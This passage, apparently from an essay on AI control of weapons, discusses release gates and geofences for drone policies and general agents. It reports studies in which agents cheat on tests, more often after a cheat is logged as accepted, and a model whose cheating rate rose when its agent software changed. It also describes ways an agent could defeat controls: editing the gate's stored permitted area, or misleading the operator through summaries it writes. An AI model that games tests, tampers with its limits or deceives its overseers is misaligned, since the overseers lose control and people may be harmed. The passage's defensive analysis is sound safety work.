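This argument is right about the cause. There is no good reason to expect a flight policy to behave better than a boat in a video game when it is rewarded for crossing a limit. The argument is less convincing about containment, because the boat had no wrapper, and an altitude or geofence wrapper, unlike a sandbox, can be checked against physics. Limits on targets are the exception, because even a narrow policy influences the input to the gate's classifier by choosing where to fly, which gives it some of the freedom that makes general agents hard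 to contain.

### If general models directed weapons

One advantage of a general model in charge of a weapon is that when the rules of engagement changed, operators could put the new orders in its prompt, whereas a flight policy might need retraining. The model might also recognise an ambulance that nobody had thought to put on a list. But orders in a prompt, like the prohibitions in these experiments, would only make forbidden attacks less likely, and nobody could predict by how much.

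The release gate would matter more with an agent in place of a flight policy, and it would be easier to get around. The gate's logic would be the same, but an agent with access to the gate's computer might be able to edit the file that stores the permitted area, which a flight policy cannot do. The gate, its stored limits and the keys that authenticate a permission would therefore have to be on separate hardware. If the gate accepted only a target number and a request to fire, the agent would have as few possible outputs at the trigger as a flight policy has.

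The operator would be harder to protect. If the model also wrote the summary the operator used to decide, the authorisation would partly depend on the model, and the gate could not detect a misleading summary. Showing the operator the sensor data directly would help when there is time to look at it.

Several models working together would raise the problem Vaid studied, because a shared log might record a strike outside the permitted area as a success, and other agents would read it. Vaid found that a warning from an honest agent worked much better before a cheat was marked as accepted than after. Among agents that could see an unlabelled cheat, 20 per cent cheated after a warning, compared with 82 per cent once the cheat had been accepted. Vaid recommends that a system mark work as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests. For weapons, that would mean checking each strike against its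 limits before sharing its record with other agents.

A developer would also have to repeat the tests whenever the surrounding software changed. When Phan and colleagues moved one model, Muse Spark 1.3, from its maker's agent software to a general-purpose version, its average cheating rate rose from 41.6 to 96.6 per cent.
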